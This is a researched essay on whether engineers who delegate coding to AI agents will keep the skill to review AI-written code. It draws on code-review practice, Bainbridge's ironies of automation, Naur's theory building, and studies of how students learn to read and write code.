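# Human Review of AI-Written Software and the Supply of People Able to Do It

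## How AI-written code is reviewed, and the claim about expertise

In code review, someone other than the author normally examines a proposed change to a program before it is added to the main program. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review*, trace the practice back to formal, in-person inspections in the 1970s; today reviewers mostly work separately and leave written comments in a shared tool. Until recently, people had written nearly all the code under review. AI systems now write much of the new code at some large software companies, which expect their engineers to check it.

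The worry is that engineers who leave coding to AI will eventually be unable to check its code, because checking code well takes knowledge that people gain by writing it. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, calls a version of this the "paradox of supervision". Whether the worry is justified depends on what reviewers do, so it helps to follow one code change from start to finish.

### From request to release

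Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. An employee describes the feature in two sentences and assigns the task to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and submits whole changes by itself. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code for companies and volunteers, has described how its own agent, Copilot, handles such a task. The agent starts a temporary computing environment, reads the existing program and any related discussion, and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and a line-by-line comparison with the old code. It edits the files, runs the tests, and logs its main steps so people can follow its work. When it has finished, it rewrites the title and description and tags the employee for review. If the employee leaves comments, the agent revises the change.

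The heart of the shop's change might be three lines:

```
def download_orders(request):
    customer = request.args["customer"]
    return to_spreadsheet(orders_of(customer))
```

The code takes a customer number from the web request, looks up that customer's orders and returns them as a spreadsheet. The agent also writes a test that requests customer 17's orders and compares the result with a known list, and the test passes.

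Those lines still have a serious fault. Whoever sends the request controls the number in it, and the code does not check who is asking, so customer 18 can type "17" and read customer 17's purchases. A test suite is a set of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. It covers only the cases that a person or an AI thought to include, and nobody included this one. A reviewer who knows to ask where the number comes from will spot the problem in seconds, but one who doesn't will see only short, tidy code with a passing test.

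Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for its own reviewers, puts overall design first: whether the parts of the change fit together, whether they suit the rest of the system, and whether the change belongs in the program at all. (The shop may already have an export function that the agent overlooked.) After that come behaviour, including how the code handles unusual inputs, and needless complexity. Reviewers also have to check the tests, since a test is worthless if it would still pass with the code broken. Some faults, such as race conditions, hardly ever show up when the program runs. In a race condition, two operations run at once and the result depends on which finishes first, so the program may work a thousand times and then fail. According to the guide, somebody usually has to find such faults by thinking the code through. A reviewer who feels unqualified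 to judge security or privacy should bring in someone qualified.

Under the guide, reviewers may skim "generated code" but should read every function that a person wrote. "Generated code" here presumably refers to the mechanical output of older tools. Taken literally now, the advice would excuse reviewers from reading most of what an agent submits.

Google's book chapter on code review distinguishes three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the program agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with company training in the programming language confirms that the code follows its conventions. Often one person gives all three. Google considers it more important for review to produce code that other people will understand years later than to catch errors, partly because automated checks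 already catch some of them. Even if an AI reviewer caught every error, therefore, it might still be that nobody at the company understood the program.

Settings partly determine who may approve an agent's work. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a reviewer other than the employee who requested the change must supply any required approval. By default, a person must also allow the project's automated workflows to run on the agent's change, because those workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot give an approval that counts toward the required number. This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Once a change has its approvals, the team merges it into the main program, and it reaches customers with the next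 release.

### How much code is AI-written

The highest published shares of AI-written code come from companies reporting on their own code. Google's chief executive said on 22 April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn (Pichai, *Cloud Next '26*, 2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Pichai did not explain how Google measures the share.

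Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company was merging to production as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People typed less than the remaining fifth, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other tools produced some of the rest automatically. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both figures are self-reported.

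Broader measurements give lower figures, though they count different things. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. In a Harvard University study, Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed work records from more than 700 software companies and found that AI agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (pull requests) as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. That count presumably leaves out code that people produced with AI help and submitted under their own names. The 1,149 technology professionals Sonar surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article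 also notes that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured.

If the worry about reviewers is right, the problem should appear first at companies like Google and Anthropic. Evidence from an average firm in 2026 may come too early to settle much.

### The claim in four steps

Stated loosely, the claim is hard to test. It helps to break it up:

1. AI-written code needs a competent human reviewer.
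2. Competent review needs programming skill.
3. That skill comes only, or mainly, from writing code by hand.
4. AI use removes that practice, so review weakens.

The conclusion needs all four, and any one of them could be false while the other three are true.

If other checks, such as AI reviewers and better tests, caught enough faults without human help, programmers could lose their expertise without making the software worse. Some companies already act as if this were partly true. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The result is evidence that companies tolerate the practice, but it doesn't establish whether the practice is safe.

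An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic. The company later checked how it would have done on older changes, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed those bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. But it doesn't count the faults that people caught and Claude would have missed, which makes it a poor reason to remove the human reviewer.

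Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and most of the opinions they collected favour keeping people involved. Respondents typically expected AI to handle routine defects and humans to judge architecture and business logic. One doubted that AI could both write and review code, reasoning that it would miss its own mistakes. These are forecasts, though, and the survey closed ten months before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count.

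The need for programming skill is also open to question. A tester who has never written code could find the shop's leak by changing the customer number and checking what came back. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo by a practitioner at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes agent mistakes that took different levels of experience to catch. When the agent misread an incomplete description of what the software should do, catching the error took attention but no special experience. When it blamed a failed build on the wrong setting, the author recognised the true cause because they had met it many times. The author's more than twenty years of programming experience mattered most for spotting code that worked but would be hard to change later. This is one person's account of the tools of early 2025, and agents have improved since. Still, it suggests that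 programming skill may be essential for some of a reviewer's checks and unnecessary for others.

Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, reach a compatible result with more people. They studied 21 developers selected as experts in using AI at work, and found that core software engineering was one of four areas of knowledge these developers needed. Because the study included only experienced developers, it can show what experts draw on, but not what someone without the same background would have missed.

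The third step says that skill comes "only, or mainly" from writing code by hand, and the difference matters. If it comes only from that practice, nothing can replace it, but if it comes mainly from it, other training might work, perhaps at greater cost. Google's chapter describes how code authors who become proficient in one part of the program often become its owners and then review other engineers' changes. That is how one company has produced reviewers, and there may be other ways. The same chapter reports that reviewers learn new techniques from reviewing. The Thoughtworks author expects beginners who work with AI to learn as earlier ones did, by running into trouble, but is less sure that a team can handle the trouble as fast as AI produces it.

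Even if writing code by hand is irreplaceable as practice, AI use need not eliminate it. A university can keep AI out of its first programming course, and a company can reserve some tasks for beginners. Kam and colleagues similarly argue that automation should not displace developers from tasks that build long-term skill. Where agents submit a tenth of merge requests, developers probably still get plenty of practice. Less may remain at Anthropic, where one employee reported having written no code for about five months and the company expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI matches their quality. Even if practice declined, the claim that review weakens as a result would need separate evidence, since people might lose a good deal of practice before their reviews got noticeably worse.

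Review can also get worse without any loss of skill. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. It cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but line count is about the right measure of how much reviewers have to read. If reviewers at such a company start missing faults, they may be rushed, so a study that does not distinguish rushed reviewers from unskilled ones is weak support for a claim about expertise.

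### Never learning and forgetting

A student who has relied on AI from the first week may never learn to trace a value through a program and find where it goes wrong. That would be a failure of skill formation, the process of acquiring a new ability. An engineer who could do it easily five years ago and now struggles has suffered skill loss, the decline of an ability through lack of practice. Writers on the subject often put both under "deskilling", as Kam and colleagues do, but skill loss would affect the people who review code today, and they might recover with practice. A failure of skill formation could stay hidden until today's experts retire and nobody can take over.

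Skill formation and skill loss are also studied differently. Researchers can study formation by teaching people something new, with or without AI, and then testing them unaided. Such an experiment measures formation even when the participants are experienced professionals, because the material is new to them. Studying skill loss is slower because researchers have to measure an ability people already have, then measure it again after a long period of AI use.

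Many of the relevant studies are randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI. A clear difference between the groups afterwards therefore probably comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. Researchers often report that difference as an effect size, d or g, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If one group averages 65 on a quiz, the other averages 55 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

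## Arguments that reviewing code depends on having written it

A reviewer could catch the leak in the online shop's download feature by asking who sends the customer number. Some faults take more knowledge to see. Suppose an agent submits this Python function, which lets bank customers withdraw money:

```
async def withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.balance < amount:
        return "refused"
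    await log("withdrawal", amount)
    account.balance -= amount
    return "paid"
```

The function rejects any withdrawal larger than the balance. Otherwise it logs the withdrawal, subtracts the amount and returns "paid". The agent's test puts 100 in an account, withdraws 80 and checks that 20 is left. The test passes, and the code reads well.

The trouble lies in the word `await`. Programs like this one spend much of their time waiting for other machines to answer, so programmers often write them asynchronously: while one task waits, the program works on another. `await` marks a point where a task may pause. Now let two requests to withdraw 80 come in at the same moment, with 100 in the account:

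1. The first request finds 100, passes the check and pauses at the logging call.
2. The second request also finds 100, because nothing has left the account yet. It passes the check and pauses too.
3. The first request resumes and subtracts 80, which leaves 20.
4. The second request resumes and subtracts another 80. The balance is now -60.

This is a race condition. One cure is to subtract the money before logging, so that no pause separates the check from the subtraction.

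To see the fault, a reviewer has to know that other tasks can run during an `await`, and that one of them might change the same account before the function resumes. The reviewer also has to know whether `log` ever makes its caller wait, which the function's own code doesn't show. If `log` only adds a line to a list in memory, the first request finishes before the second starts, and the function is correct. If someone later changes `log`, perhaps in a different file, to send its entries over a network, the function becomes incorrect.

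An essay on glyph.im, a programmer's blog, gives almost the same example, in which money moves between two accounts. In the style of programming the author prefers, sending the log over a network forces the programmer to return to the transfer function and add a keyword that marks a wait before each logging call. The author considers this chore a useful chance to notice the problem, but admits to having typed such keywords without thinking. When an agent makes the edit, no person gets that chance.

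### Learning from one's own mistakes

Most programmers probably learn the rule about `await` from a tutorial. Remembering it at the right moment is harder when reviewing someone else's tidy code. That ability may depend on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. One common view is that people gain this knowledge by making mistakes and dealing with the consequences.

The glyph.im author helped write a multiplayer text adventure with a mechanical cockroach that was supposed to leap out of players' hands. Because of many faults like the one above, the cockroach leapt out but also stayed in the player's hands, and the copies multiplied until they filled every player's inventory. In months of debugging, the team could reproduce the problem only occasionally, and they finally got rid of it by rewriting the whole system. Someone who has been through that is presumably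 more suspicious of an `await` between a check and an action than someone who has only read a definition of this kind of fault.

But teachers can also teach this fault directly. The essay explains it in a few paragraphs, which readers can follow without having caused a race condition themselves. A course could give students twenty functions that check something, wait and then act, and have them find the broken ones. A team could add a question to its review checklist, or require a test with two simultaneous withdrawals. This reply seems right for faults that people already know about.

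The case for training reviewers to recognise known faults is less convincing for faults that nobody has listed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how to train operators of automated industrial plants. Drawing on earlier research, she wrote that practice in recognising faults does not prepare people for unknown ones or teach them to choose a remedy. She also expected people to understand and remember little of what they were taught in a classroom without practical exercises, because such knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness".

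But her remedy included practice on simulators, some of which could be very simple. The programming equivalent might be having students diagnose and repair broken programs. So the argument from tacit knowledge gives decent support to the idea that reviewers need practice with feedback, but it doesn't show whether they have to get that practice by writing new code by hand.

### Knowing one particular program

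In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers have of the program they built, which he called a theory, and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world, justify the way each part is written, and see how best to modify it when needs change.

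His main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full program text, the documentation and a good deal of written design discussion, and it submitted its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the compiler's structure already had suitable facilities and the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

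Group A was in effect reviewing code, and they seem to have been good at it because they had written the program. Tests alone would not have replaced them because, as Naur observed, there are usually many ways to make a change that produce the right behaviour, and only some of them fit the design.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a more mixed case. An engineer there had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code. When it crashed for one user, Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, a technique that can run out of memory in Python. Claude rewrote the function and submitted the change. The engineer admits that this explanation seemed plausible months after writing the function, and that the change stopped the crash. But the tool now produced no output, and its tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files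 whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac treated as the same name. Knowing the program helped the engineer reject Claude's diagnosis, because the function never called itself more than a few times. But the empty output and failing tests would also have alerted a reviewer who had not written the code.

Naur's argument supports less than people sometimes take from it. As Dave (2023) points out in *Dave's Paper Notes*, Naur's "theory" is of one particular program. It is not skill at programming in general, so a brilliant programmer who joined the team last week doesn't have it. Naur thought newcomers could learn the theory of a program they hadn't written by working closely with people who already had it, much as students learn a musical instrument under supervision. But he ruled out recovering it from documents alone. He called a program dead once the team that held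 its theory had broken up, even if the program still ran and gave useful results.

By that standard, a program that agents wrote and no person has studied was never alive, unless the agents themselves hold its theory. Naur thought only people could, because the theory depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, such as those between faces or tunes. His argument looks weaker now that computers recognise faces without anyone writing down the rules. An agent that could explain, justify and sensibly extend a large program would meet much of his definition. In late 2025, the Trail of Bits engineer had the impression that language models approach a program like a person on their first day, with no idea why things are the way they are. Agents may improve on that. But if they come to hold the theory and people don't, people will review code from group B's position.

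### Supervising a machine that does the work

Bainbridge argues that operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. They also watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure is likely to call for unusual actions, so operators then need more skill than usual, yet they have had little practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her account thus covers both operators who lose their skills and later operators who never acquire them.

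Bainbridge saw a further problem with monitoring. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is unclear how a person could judge which of those decisions to accept. She called this an impossible task. A person reviewing an agent's code is in a similar position, at least for the parts of the work that the agent does better.

The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow* (2026) is a software engineer's account of falling out of practice. The author had coded for over a decade but now worked largely through agents. They took a coding test and gave up on a simple problem. They could have explained the solution, or even taught it, but could not write the code for a tree, a common branching data structure. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the test was of writing code, and the author still understood the solution. A reviewer may need that understanding more than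 the ability to write a tree from memory.

Reviewing code also differs from operating a plant. Bainbridge's operators might have only minutes or seconds to steady a process, and part of their skill was physical timing. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a change if the employer allows it, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Reviewers also examine changes every day, whereas an operator might rarely touch the controls.

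That last difference may shrink as agents make fewer mistakes. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. She suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get little practice on the job.

### The comparison with compilers

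Programmers have given up a skill before, apparently without much harm. Many once wrote assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to a single machine instruction. According to *LLMs are compilers*, that skill became irrelevant once compilers could translate code into machine instructions well, and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind coding agents, are now causing a similar change. Another post on the same blog, *When compilers were the AI that scared programmers*, notes that programmers in the 1950s and 1960s were at first sceptical about compilers too.

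People often compare AI models to compilers to argue that reviewers don't need to have written code. Compilers translate languages such as C into machine instructions, and C programmers mostly don't review those instructions at all, so they aren't an example of people reviewing well what they cannot write. They are an example of human review of the output becoming unnecessary, and the same might happen with AI-written code if language models came to deserve the trust that people place in compilers.

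A compiler must preserve the meaning of its input, a requirement Trail of Bits calls semantic preservation. If a C program adds x and y, the machine instructions must add x and y, and any change of meaning is a bug in the compiler. Programmers can therefore find their own mistakes by reading their source code. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* notes that when a program misbehaves, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have met a faulty compiler. A request in English specifies far less about what the code must do. A model told to add error handling might add checks on the input, return error codes or just log the problem. *I still care about the code* (2025), from the same Thoughtworks series as the memo on developer skills, calls language models "inferrers" and not compilers.

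Many people attribute the difference between compilers and AI assistants to determinism. Smith, in *Will AI Coding Assistants “Deskill” Us?* (2026), points out that a given compiler always turns the same source code into the same output, while an AI assistant's output is probabilistic. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* reasonably replies that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unpredictable parts, such as caches and simultaneous tasks, and can do so with language models by using specifications, tests and human checks. Variation is often harmless, since two different correct versions of `withdraw` would both be fine. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model could produce the faulty version every time.

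The harder problem is that requests leave things out. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) distinguishes cases where the speaker would accept any of several outcomes from cases where the speaker has one in mind and expects the listener to infer it. For example, "Let customers withdraw money" leaves open both the wording of the log entry and what happens when two withdrawals coincide. The bank won't care about the wording, but it cares a great deal about how the two withdrawals are handled, so somebody has to check that the agent guessed correctly.

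A better model would guess correctly more often, but some information may be missing from the request. The Trail of Bits engineer asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three gave the same natural answer, which changed the function's meaning. Python's integers can grow without limit, while C does not define what happens when a signed integer gets too big. An exact translation would depend on what the original programmer expected to happen in that case, which isn't in the code.

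Compilers also have gaps. Cryptographic code, for example, has to take the same time whatever the input, because an attacker can learn secrets from differences in timing. Most languages give programmers no way to require this, so until recently, according to Trail of Bits, developers resorted to writing such parts in assembly. Most programmers could forget assembly partly because a few specialists still knew how to write it.

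The comparison would hold much better if people stated their requests exactly. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes an experimental language in which the programmer writes only specifications, which state what the software must do. A language model writes the code and the proofs, and the system requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous. The language's designers conclude that nobody ever needs to read the resulting code, though producing it is currently expensive. Someone still has to notice when an unambiguous specification is wrong. For example, a bank could specify unambiguously that a withdrawal checks the balance, logs the request and then subtracts the money, while allowing other withdrawals to run between those steps. Two withdrawals could then both pass the check and together overdraw the account.

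### Code that nobody had to understand

Reviewers have always approved code they had not written, but Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that working with AI requires a better understanding of the system than working without it. A person making a non-trivial change to unfamiliar code has to understand the code first, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. When an agent makes the change and the automated tests pass, nothing forces anyone to understand the code, and a reviewer can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it.

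Spinellis adds that people are poor judges of their own understanding. In well-known research, people with little competence overestimated it, which would put junior programmers at particular risk. In other research, students believed they understood devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers much better than they did. Spinellis suggests that the same could apply to algorithms and software architecture. He also expects faults in AI-written code to be harder to spot, because a language model produces plausible-looking text whether or not it is correct, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily.

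Most of this reasoning is by analogy. Understanding a photocopier may not be much like understanding a function, and programmers can at least run the function to check their understanding. The point about the control gate is more original, and it implies that a review of the same quality leaves the team knowing less when an agent wrote the code, however skilled the reviewers are. When a colleague writes a change, at least one person has probably understood it before review begins, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the only person who ever tries to.

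### A causal theory from practitioners' accounts

The most systematic version of the worry comes from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They gathered 38,709 public documents, mostly Reddit threads along with blog posts and articles, and drew a sample of 3,100 from those of 2025 and 2026 that dealt with code review. A language model labelled passages in the sample and attached a verbatim quotation to each label. The researchers then used some 4,800 labels to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Five of its numbered propositions bear on whether reviewers will keep their ability:

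| Proposition | Proposed cause | Proposed effect |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | AI-written code looks polished | Reviewers look less closely and catch less |
| P7 | Nobody can explain why the code is as it is | Review becomes slower, less effective and less motivating |
| P12 | Reviewers look less closely | Their reviewing skill grows less |
| P13 | Programmers write less code and receive poorer reviews of it | Their coding skill suffers, and their reviewing skill with it |
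| P15 | Reviewers look less closely at code whose purpose is obscure | Comprehension debt grows, which weakens later review and makes the program harder to maintain |

Comprehension debt is the growing part of a working program that nobody on the team understands. The propositions form a loop. Agents produce more code than reviewers can read carefully, so reviewers skim. They learn little from skimming and understand the program less well, which makes the next change harder to review well. Meanwhile they write less code themselves, so they have no other way to regain that understanding. `withdraw` could easily be approved this way because it looks tidy and its test passes, and a tired reviewer who approves it learns nothing about `await`.

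P13 comes closest to the claim that review depends on writing. One practitioner in the sample asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" But people do judge work they could not produce. Film critics do not have to be able to direct, and a diner can tell that a soup is too salty. Another practitioner also compared review to tasting food, but as a warning: "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish."

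A food critic can judge a dish without being able to cook it because the faults can be tasted, but some faults in code don't show up in ordinary use. `withdraw` seems fine to anyone who tries a single withdrawal, so a reviewer has to imagine two simultaneous ones to find the fault. A good tester might do that without being able to write the function, so the critic comparison does weaken, for some faults, the claim that reviewing code depends on having written it. The comparison applies less well to design. Group B could presumably have used the finished compiler without noticing anything wrong, and the damage would have appeared only as later programmers tried to change it. Researchers have directly measured how closely the ability to read code is related to the ability to write it.

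Agarwal and colleagues have not tested their theory. Their material shows what practitioners post, and perhaps what they believe. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have written some of the documents, and that early adopters with strong opinions and companies with products to sell are over-represented. They turned to theory because their data on pull requests supported opposite conclusions under different, reasonable ways of counting. Testing P13 would mean comparing reviewers who had the same time and knew the program equally well but had written different amounts of code.

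Reviewers also need not get worse under the theory. Agarwal and colleagues think the outcome depends on how a team organises its reviews and on its people's expertise. If reviewers learn less because they look less closely, closer review should teach them more. One practitioner in the sample reported that reviewing AI-written pull requests "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". Review might then replace some of the training that people used to get from writing code.

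To learn from review, people need to find out what they missed. A programmer who writes a faulty function often finds out within seconds, when it crashes or fails a test. But a reviewer who approves a `withdraw` function that allows a negative balance may not hear about the fault for months, and a different colleague may be the one who fixes it. A company could provide this feedback by tracing each serious fault back to the person who approved it, or by adding known faults to practice reviews. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Some distrust may be useful with coding agents, however. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied report that sceptical reviewers read more closely and catch more, though they also take longer.

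## Studies of how people learn to read and write code

The third step of the claim is that the skill reviewers need comes only, or mainly, from writing code by hand. Researchers studied how beginners learn to read and write code long before coding agents existed, largely because so many students were struggling. In 2001 the McCracken group, a team of computing teachers, set programming tasks for students at four universities in two countries. The students averaged about 20%, according to *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022). CS1 is the usual name for a first university programming course.

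Three years later another group gave students short pieces of code and multiple-choice questions about what the code would do or which line was missing. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) reports that about a quarter of those students did no better than guessing. Perhaps some students couldn't write code because they couldn't yet read it. That would be nearly the reverse of the claim that reviewers' ability to read code well depends on having written code.

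### Tracing, explaining and writing

These studies distinguish three skills. Take three lines of code in which `a`, `b` and `c` hold numbers:

```
c = b
b = a
a = c
```

Tracing code means following its execution by hand. Given the three lines `c = b; b = a; a = c`, if `a` starts at 1 and `b` at 2, then `c` becomes 2, `b` becomes 1 and `a` becomes 2. Explaining the code means giving its overall purpose, which is to swap `a` and `b`. Writing means producing such lines when asked for a swap. Venables, Tan and Lister (2009), in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, put these three lines in an exam at the end of a first programming course. Of the 32 students, 14 gave the purpose and 16 earned only one mark out of four.

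Lopez and colleagues had analysed a similar exam a year earlier. Of the 78 students who took it, after one semester of the language Java, 38 agreed to the use of their papers. The researchers asked how much of the variance in writing scores, meaning the spread between students, the other scores could explain. At 0%, a student's tracing score is no help in predicting the writing score, and at 100% it predicts it exactly. Tracing simple code without loops (instructions that repeat) had no significant relationship with writing. Tracing loops did, and so did explaining:

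| Predictor of writing score | 2008 exam, 38 students | 2009 exam, 32 students |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing loops | 39% | 50% |
| Explaining | 31% | 49% |
| Both together | 46% | 66% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because the skills overlap. In the 2008 exam, only tracing could account for 15% of the variance, only explaining could account for 7%, and either could account for another 24%. Several later papers, including one by Venables and colleagues, quote the 15% and 7% as the total each skill accounts for on its own, which makes the original relationship look much weaker than it was. Venables and colleagues compared their own 50% for tracing with the 15%, and took the gap as a sign that the result depends on the exact questions. The comparable figure is 39%, which includes the shared 24%, and with so few students chance could easily produce the difference between 39%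 and 50%.

Students' scores on reading code predicted their scores on writing it about as well as another writing test did. In the 2009 exam, scores on tracing and explaining code together accounted for 64% of the variance in students' scores on writing two programs with loops. Scores on writing a third program, which needed no loop, accounted for 54%.

Being able to explain code seemed to matter most for writing it among students who could already trace it. Of the 24 students who traced more than half the loops correctly, twelve explained both pieces of code, and ten of those twelve wrote the loop programs well. The other twelve explained at most one piece, and only two of them wrote the programs well. No student who traced less than half the loops correctly explained both pieces.

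Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009), in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, found a similar pattern at another university, where students learned Python. They kept only the 146 students who had done well on three easier questions, then compared their answers to harder ones. The writing task was to find the elements that occur exactly twice in a list. Of the 86 students who traced all three loop or repetition questions correctly, 65% wrote a good answer. Of the 22 who traced one or none, only two did. But one student wrote well despite tracing and explaining poorly, and five were better at explaining than tracing, so Lister and colleagues rejected the idea that students must learn the skills in a strict order.

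### What the correlations leave open

These exam results could equally mean that reading builds writing skill, that practice in writing builds reading skill, or that something else builds both. Venables and colleagues raise the possibility that students who work harder get better at everything. Lopez and colleagues tried to allow for general ability by first subtracting whatever an essay question in the same exam could predict, but they acknowledged that one question can't capture every personal factor that affects a mark.

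Venables and colleagues still thought tracing came before writing, partly because they saw a threshold. Students who traced fewer than half the simple loops correctly mostly wrote code badly. Above that point, tracing scores explained 6% of the variance in writing scores, compared with 51% across the whole class. This drop is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a correlation usually shrinks when researchers look only at people with similar scores.

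Fowler and colleagues tried to settle the order with far more data. They used four exams from an introductory Python course for students in non-technical subjects; 674 students took the first exam and 612 the last. They measured how well the scores fitted every possible diagram in which arrows link four skills (putting lines in order, tracing, explaining and writing) without forming a loop. Of the 151 diagrams that put writing last, a simplified version of the one from 2008 ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams. Several diagrams tied for best on each exam, but none was among the best on more than one exam, and an arrow between the same two skills could point either way.

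Testing more students probably wouldn't have helped. Fowler and colleagues note that scores collected at a single time can reveal a strict prerequisite, such as algebra for calculus, but that these programming skills are too closely related for this method to work. They conclude that researchers would have to teach the skills in different orders and compare the results.

These exams are also limited as evidence for the claim about reviewers. All the students were on courses that taught them to write code, so the exams can't show how well someone who had learned only by reading code would read it.

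The researchers who argued that reading comes early also thought that writing code helps people read it. Venables and colleagues point out that students who have just written code need to explain it to themselves to check that it does what they intended, and may have to trace it when it doesn't. A student who asks an agent for the code could still do both, but would have less reason to.

Lister and colleagues nevertheless warn that writing a lot of code may be counterproductive for students who can't yet trace or explain it. They tend to change their code haphazardly and run it again. Programmers who used punched cards waited overnight for results, so they had to think first or risk losing a day to a careless mistake. By 2009 students could try again with one click, and the paper describes them "trying to get the computer to do the thinking for them". Writing code by hand therefore didn't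 guarantee understanding, even without AI.

### Putting lines in order

Experiments that change what students practise are a better test than exam correlations. Fowler and colleagues describe one by Kumar (2013), in which students took a writing test, practised tracing and then took another writing test. They did significantly better the second time, particularly at using correct syntax, the grammar of a programming language. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that they improved partly because they had already taken one test. The experiment also tested whether tracing improves writing, but the claim about reviewers is that writing improves reading.

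Other researchers have replaced writing itself, often with Parsons problems, in which the learner gets the lines of a program in scrambled order and has to rearrange them. Lopez and colleagues used one about counting how often a letter occurs in a word. In Python it might look like this:

```
count += 1
return count
def count_letter(word, letter):
for character in word:
count = 0
if character == letter:
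```

The learner has to think about what happens when the program runs but doesn't have to remember any syntax. If `count = 0` goes inside the loop, for example, the total resets to zero at every letter. But a learner can place some lines by rule of thumb, such as putting `return` at the end. Students in the 2008 exam averaged 83% on their version of the puzzle and 37% on the writing questions, and Lopez and colleagues suspected that such shortcuts had made the puzzle too easy.

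Ericson, Margulieux and Rick (2017) compared solving Parsons problems with fixing faulty code and with writing equivalent code. Codio, which offers such puzzles on its teaching platform, says in its post *Parsons Problems* that the puzzles took significantly less time. The researchers found no significant difference in how much students learned or retained a week later. If writing code by hand were the only way to learn, the students who wrote it should have learned more.

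But "no significant difference" can also mean that a study was too small to detect one, or that nobody learned much. Hou, Ericson and Wang (2022) illustrate the second possibility in *Using Adaptive Parsons Problems to Scaffold Write-Code Problems*, which offered Parsons problems as help to students who were struggling to write code. Among 81 undergraduates, the help reduced the time spent on the writing problems, but neither the students who had it nor those who didn't showed a significant learning gain.

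One variant of the puzzle includes distractors, which are extra lines that don't belong in the solution and often contain a common mistake. The learner has to reject `if character != letter:` in favour of the correct line, much as a reviewer might. *Distractors in parsons problems decrease learning efficiency for young novice programmers* describes an experiment in which distractors reduced success on the puzzles by 26% and made the puzzles take longer. Learners who had practised with distractors did no better on transfer tasks, which test whether learning carries over to new problems. This result is discouraging for training reviewers, but the participants were young beginners, and an adult who already knows the language might get more from choosing between similar lines.

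### Studying finished solutions

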